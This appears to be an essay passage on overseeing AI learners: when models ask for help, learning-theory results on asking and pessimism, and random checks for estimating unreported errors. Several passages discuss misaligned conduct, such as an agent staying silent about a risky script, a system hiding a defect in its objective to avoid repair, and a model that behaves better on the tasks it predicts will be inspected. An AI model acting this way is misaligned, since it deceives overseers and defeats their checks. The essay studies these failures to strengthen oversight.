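Shared mistakes are harder to deal with. If most overseers like flattery, they agree with one another, so the method rates them as reliable and discounts the few who object. A developer can guard against this by including some questions with known answers, but questions of taste and values may not have known answers.

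Written corrections are harder to combine than votes. A developer could split them into separate claims, such as "vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00", and weigh the evidence for each. Some claims will conflict because people want different things. In those cases, treating the minority as unreliable would train the model to ignore what they want.

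## What happens when a learner chooses its own supervision?

If a model asks for help only when it is unsure, its overseer won't see the mistakes it makes confidently. Asking more questions of the same sort doesn't help, because the model still won't ask about answers it is wrongly confident in.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied this in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level, so the agent learned to run to the right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent jumped over it and kept running.

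The researchers let this agent ask a second agent for help, one that had trained with the coin in different places. They tried five rules for when to ask, all based on how unsure the agent was about its next action. Over 1,000 levels, every rule beat having no help. But the agent rarely asked when the misplaced coin was in front of it, and mostly asked after it had passed the coin and reached the right-hand wall. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, probably because some of the help then came early in the level.

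Rules that looked for unusual observations did about as well as asking at random. To see how much better a rule could do, the researchers trained two directly on the test levels, which a developer normally couldn't do. Both did far better than random asking. The rule that used the screen image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other used only the agent's internal representation of the screen. It asked more often without the coin (13.4%) than with it (6.1%), and seemed to rely on ledges, where the coin often sat. Trinh and colleagues suspect that the agent's representation doesn't include the coin, because the agent never needed to detect it in training. If so, no rule that uses only the agent's internal state can detect that the coin has moved.

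### Active learning for opaque predictors

Christiano posed a theoretical version of this problem in *Active learning for opaque predictors*. A predictor may rely on a wrong hypothesis that matches the right one almost everywhere. In his example, a predictor gives a 50% probability to the ordinary explanation of what it observes and 50% to the idea that a hostile party is simulating everything. The two hypotheses might differ only in a few situations that the simulator picked in order to cause harm. One human answer in such a situation would rule out the simulation, so the aim is to get feedback there early.

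In the post, a system answers questions by predicting what a person would say. It has these parts:

- **N** is the number of questions the system answers each day, say 100,000. A person has time to answer only one of them.
- **Predict** is the prediction algorithm, which trains on the person's answers.
- **GoodEnough** is some predictor, unknown to the developer, whose answers are always acceptable. Any predictor whose expected loss over a day's questions is less than 1 bit worse is acceptable too.
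- **R** is the most by which Predict's total loss can exceed GoodEnough's over any sequence of training examples, say 10 bits.

The loss on a question is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the person's actual answer, so giving that answer a probability of 50% loses 1 bit. A day is bad if at least one of its N predictions is unacceptable. The developer wants to choose the daily question to minimize the number of bad days.

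If the learner chooses questions at random, there can be up to N × R bad days. On a bad day, Predict's expected loss over all N questions is at least 1 bit higher than GoodEnough's, so the expected gap on a randomly chosen question is at least 1/N of a bit. These gaps can't add up to more than R bits. With N = 10 and R = 100,000, that allows 1,000,000 bad days, or about 2,700 years.

Christiano didn't think any strategy could guarantee fewer than min(2^R, N) bad days. With R = 10, this is 1,024. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely models of the person, one of which is right. Each model agrees with the others except on one question of its own, where it predicts something odd. A predictor that starts by giving all the models equal weight can lose at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits more than the right model, so the example stays within the limit R.

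A person's answer to model 37's question shows only whether model 37 is right. It usually isn't, so the answer rules out one model and leaves 1,023. If each question could split the remaining models in half, ten answers would be enough. Until the right model is found, the system keeps getting that model's question wrong, and every day is bad. When there are fewer questions than models, the developer can work through all N questions, so the bound is the smaller of the two numbers.

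Christiano would have been very happy with a guarantee of at most 2^R bad days, or any number that didn't depend on N. If a predictor keeps an explicit list of hypotheses, and those about as good as GoodEnough hold at least a thousandth of the total weight, standard methods limit the bad days to 1,000. The developer asks each day about the question on which the hypotheses disagree most, but an opaque predictor, such as a neural network, has no list of hypotheses to compare.

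Christiano also considered using Predict to find the questions it would answer badly. But a large loss may only mean that the person's answer was unpredictable. A developer needs to know the gap between Predict and GoodEnough, and he saw no clear way to estimate it from Predict alone.

### The replies

One reply pointed out that when a system searches for disagreement, a hostile hypothesis could disagree with the others on a strange question that harms the person who reads it. The reply suggested considering only questions that come up naturally. The system would compare the predictors that had done well so far, and ask the person whenever those predictors disagreed significantly. A hostile predictor could then act only when a suitable question came up, because it couldn't introduce one of its own. However, the predictors might disagree when nobody has time to answer. To reduce this risk,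 the system could forecast upcoming questions and ask about some of them beforehand.

Christiano doubted that this would be enough for the systems he had in mind, in which one answer depends on a huge tree of others. To estimate how many prime numbers have 100 binary digits, a person might ask the system how many start with 10 and how many start with 11, and each question would split again. The full tree has more than 10³⁰ questions. One absurd answer deep in it could spoil the final estimate, and a random check would almost never find it.

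The same respondent proposed starting at the top of the tree. If two predictors disagree about the final estimate, the developer checks which of the smaller questions they disagree about and follows the disagreement down. In a tree 100 levels deep, this takes hundreds of steps. The method works only when the disagreement affects the answer at the top, and it still needs at least two predictors to compare. The replies help with a known set of predictors but don't solve the problem of a single opaque one.

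### "I don't know" as an answer

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a closely related problem called inductive ambiguity identification. The learner must notice when its training data don't determine the right answer, and ask a person only then.

In an old parable, the US army trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It did remarkably well, but researchers then noticed that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network had learned to measure brightness. A better system would have detected that it had no pictures of Soviet tanks on cloudy days and asked about one.

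The KWIK framework, short for "Knows What It Knows", makes this demand precise. Li, Littman and Walsh introduced it in 2008. A KWIK learner must either be accurate or say "I don't know", and it may say "I don't know" only a limited number of times. In outline:

1. The learner keeps every hypothesis that still fits the evidence.
2. If all of them give the same answer to a new case, it gives that answer.
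3. If they disagree, it says "I don't know" and a person supplies the answer.
4. It discards the hypotheses that got the case wrong.

A learner considering the hypotheses "the label depends on the tank" and "the label depends on brightness" would say "I don't know" when shown an American tank in sunshine. The person's reply would show which hypothesis was right.

Each "I don't know" removes at least one hypothesis, so a KWIK learner with 1,000 hypotheses says it at most 999 times. A learner that follows the majority of its remaining hypotheses, and hears the right answer every time, makes at most nine mistakes, because each mistake removes at least half of those hypotheses. The KWIK learner may ask far more questions, but it makes no mistakes, whereas the majority-following learner makes its mistakes without warning.

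This guarantee holds only if one of the hypotheses is right. Suppose the person cares whether a tank is armed, but no hypothesis involves weapons. The learner may discard all but one hypothesis, then answer with complete confidence and never ask again. A later version of KWIK tolerates some errors of this kind, but even for simple linear hypotheses, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. As of 2016, Taylor and colleagues knew of efficient KWIK methods only for sets of hypotheses much simpler than neural networks.

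### Asking before an irreversible mistake

A surgical robot can make mistakes it can't recover from, but most learning theory assumes that a learner can recover from any mistake and so can try everything to see what works. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor, a supervisor who shows what they would do in the present situation. The agent tries to maximise its chance of getting through all T steps without irreparable harm. It should end up almost as safe as the mentor, and the share of steps on which it asks for help should shrink towards zero.

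They first prove that this is impossible in general. Even with a perfectly safe mentor, any agent that asks on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where knowing the right action in one doesn't help the agent find the right action in another. The agent has to guess in every region it hasn't asked about. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the risks add up. If each carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one over 10,000 wrong guesses is about 0.005%.

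The result becomes positive if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn. Both results assume local generalisation, which means that if the mentor would take an action in one situation, taking it in a similar situation adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as good for a 3.1 mm spot. If L is 0.02 per millimetre, reusing the decision adds at most 0.2 percentage points of risk.

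Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents that must also do their job well, when one action can permanently change what is possible later. At each step, their agent does the following:

1. It works out what it would do, based on the mentor's earlier answers.
2. It looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that same action.
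3. If even that situation is too different, it asks the mentor and copies the reply.
4. It also asks at random, with a fixed probability, however familiar the situation is.

The agent's average performance per step approaches the mentor's. Over T steps, the number of questions grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The table gives this number for a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

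| Dimensions | Questions in 1,000,000 steps | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% |
| 100 | 934,000 | 93% |

With ten dimensions, the share falls to 10% only after about 10²² steps. The researchers say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, though they expect that starting with existing examples would reduce the number of questions.

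The agent also has to measure similarity perfectly, which would require a flawless detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has one. If the CoinRun agent judged similarity by an internal representation that left out the coin, a level with the coin in the middle would look familiar, and the second and third steps would never trigger a question. The agent could ask about that level only through the random questions in the fourth step.

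A good mentor may also be too expensive or unavailable. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), Plaut considers an agent that can decline to act instead of asking a mentor. This can work when the agent starts with a policy that is reliable in familiar situations. But if every situation is far from what the agent knows, it has no safe way to learn which actions are good.

### Agents that assume the worst

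*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that holds many models of how the world works and gives each a probability. If the agent is 95% pessimistic, it considers the most probable models until their probabilities add up to 95%, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result among them. It asks its mentor when the mentor might do much better than this plan, or when every plan has a worst case of zero reward.

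The safety argument covers disasters that nobody has described to the agent. For any event that has never happened, such as the loss of a company's backups, there is a model that matches the real world until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. No past observation can contradict this model. A sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps it under consideration and so avoids the event, unless the mentor causes it first. The probability that the agent is the first to cause the event is at most

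(1 − β) / (c × w).

Here β is the degree of pessimism, w is the probability the agent first gave to the true model, and c is how probable the "zero reward" model was relative to the true one. If w and c are both 1%, β has to be 99.9999% to keep the risk below 1%.

In the long run, the agent does at least as well as its mentor, and the probability of asking falls to zero. The agent can also improve on the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to pick heads or tails, and heads earns more, the agent learns to favour heads. But the theorem assumes that the true model is among those the agent considers, and building the agent would take far too much computation. Cohen and Hutter also don't say how long the agent takes to achieve these results.

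*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gives a simpler design with a rate of improvement. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent treats a very large loss as possible. After a long run of good rewards, trying anything new offers it little gain and risks that loss. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls below a threshold.

The agent also hands control to a mentor at random times. The probability of a random handover at step t is t^(−1/3), which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. Handovers get longer as this probability falls, so the mentor's share of the steps shrinks slowly. If the agent values each future step 1% less than the one before, a handover at step 1,000,000 lasts about 230 steps, and the mentor is still in control about 70% of the time. Over the first T steps, the agent does about as well as its best mentor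 on all but a number of steps that grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3).

Unlike the handovers triggered by low predicted value, the random ones are meant to let the agent discover good strategies it would otherwise have no reason to try. As in the work by Plaut and colleagues, the guarantee doesn't depend only on the agent's own assessment of when it needs help.

### What asking and silence earn

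If training rewards every question, a model can earn more by asking needless ones. HiL-Bench's training reward counters this by penalizing irrelevant questions, but an ordinary user often can't tell whether a question was necessary.

Penalising a model for being corrected creates the opposite problem. Suppose an agent has written a script to move customer records, and thinks there is a 30% chance that the script deletes some. Each correction lowers the agent's score by 1 point. If the agent points out the risk, the overseer checks the script and finds any fault, so the expected penalty is 0.3. If it says nothing, the overseer inspects only 10% of scripts, so the expected penalty is 0.03, and training on these scores favours staying silent.

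A developer can reverse this by charging more for faults that the agent didn't report. If a reported fault costs c, an unreported one costs d when an overseer finds it, and overseers inspect a share q of the work, then reporting is better when

c < q × d.

At q = 10%, the penalty for an unreported fault has to be more than ten times the penalty for a reported one. Removing the penalty for reported faults would also work, though the agent might then report faults it could easily have fixed. Neither scheme makes an agent report a fault it doesn't suspect.

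A more capable system might have a reason to hide problems even without such a penalty. Taylor and colleagues point out that programmers who discover a defect in a system's objective will want to repair it. A system that understands this has an incentive to conceal the defect, since the repair would make it less likely to achieve its present objective. The assistance-game argument that an uncertain agent welcomes correction doesn't apply to an agent that is confident in the wrong objective.

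Questions also direct an overseer's attention. If a coding agent asks 50 questions about the layout of a web page and none about how it stores passwords, its overseer will spend their time on layout. The agent may not intend this if it is unsure about layout and wrongly confident about passwords. Questions can reassure people too, as they seemed to in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues.

### Estimating the mistakes nobody asked about

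Suppose two models each do 1,000 tasks, and each asks for help with the 100 it is least sure of. The overseer finds that each model would have got 40 of its 100 wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in the 100 tasks it asked about | 40 | 40 |
| Mistakes in the other 900 tasks | 9 | 180 |
| True error rate without help | 4.9% | 22% |
| Error rate among its questions | 40% | 40% |

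The overseer's records for the two models are identical. Someone who takes the questions as typical will conclude that both models are wrong 40% of the time, while someone who assumes the models were right whenever they didn't ask will put the figure at 4%. Both figures are wrong for both models, and collecting more questions wouldn't show that Model B makes 20 times as many confident mistakes as Model A.

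Random checks can separate them. The overseer picks 90 of the other 900 tasks by lot and inspects them. Each task has a 10% chance of inspection, so every mistake found stands for ten:

estimated error rate = (40 + 10 × mistakes found in the checks) / 1,000.

On average, the checks find 0.9 mistakes for Model A and 18 for Model B. The estimates therefore average (40 + 9) / 1,000 = 4.9% and (40 + 180) / 1,000 = 22%, which are the true rates. Such estimates are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average over all the random samples that could have been drawn. Plaut and colleagues use the same method in their proof. Their agent asks at random on a fraction k/T of steps, and multiplying each observed error by T/k gives an unbiased estimate of the errors over all T steps.

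The estimate is right only on average, though. There is a 39% chance that the 90 checks find none of Model A's nine confident mistakes. The method also fails if the model can influence which tasks the overseer inspects, or can predict which ones will be inspected and take more care with them.

### Using both, and what it costs

Defenders of asking can reply that an overseer can use both questions and random checks. Questions are good at finding mistakes that a model suspects, and random checks measure the rest. In the example, the overseer reviewed 190 tasks for each model. The table compares this with using all 190 reviews for random checks.

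| Use of 190 reviews | Mistakes found, Model A | Mistakes found, Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions and 90 random checks | 40.9 | 58 |
| 190 random checks | 9.3 | 41.8 |

Combining questions with the 90 checks finds more mistakes for both models and, unlike questions alone, gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate. However, the checks nearly double the overseer's work, and for Model A they find less than one extra mistake on average, so a developer under pressure will be tempted to drop them. But the developer can't know that a model is as good as Model A without doing the checks.

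Overseers can do less checking by inspecting some kinds of work less often than others. They might inspect half of all payments and 2% of formatting changes. Their estimate of the number of mistakes stays unbiased as long as every task has a known, nonzero chance of inspection and each mistake found is weighted by the inverse of that chance. A mistake found in a payment would count as two, and one found in formatting would count as 50. The estimate for formatting would be noisier.

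Rare failures still take a lot of work to find. If a model fails once in 1,000 tasks, an overseer needs about 3,000 random checks for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. At five minutes each, that is 250 hours. The tank classifier and the CoinRun agent fail often once conditions change, so a few dozen checks under the new conditions would be enough. Random checks are nearly useless for finding a fault that appears on one question in 100,000, which is why Christiano wanted a better method.

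When a mistake is irreversible, the check also has to come before the action, which delays the work. Inspecting 10% of actions still misses nine in ten confident mistakes. The overseer must also be able to recognise the mistake. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that writes novels and learns to plagiarise, rewording existing books enough to defeat a text search. A reader who picks one of its novels at random and has never read the original will count it as a success.
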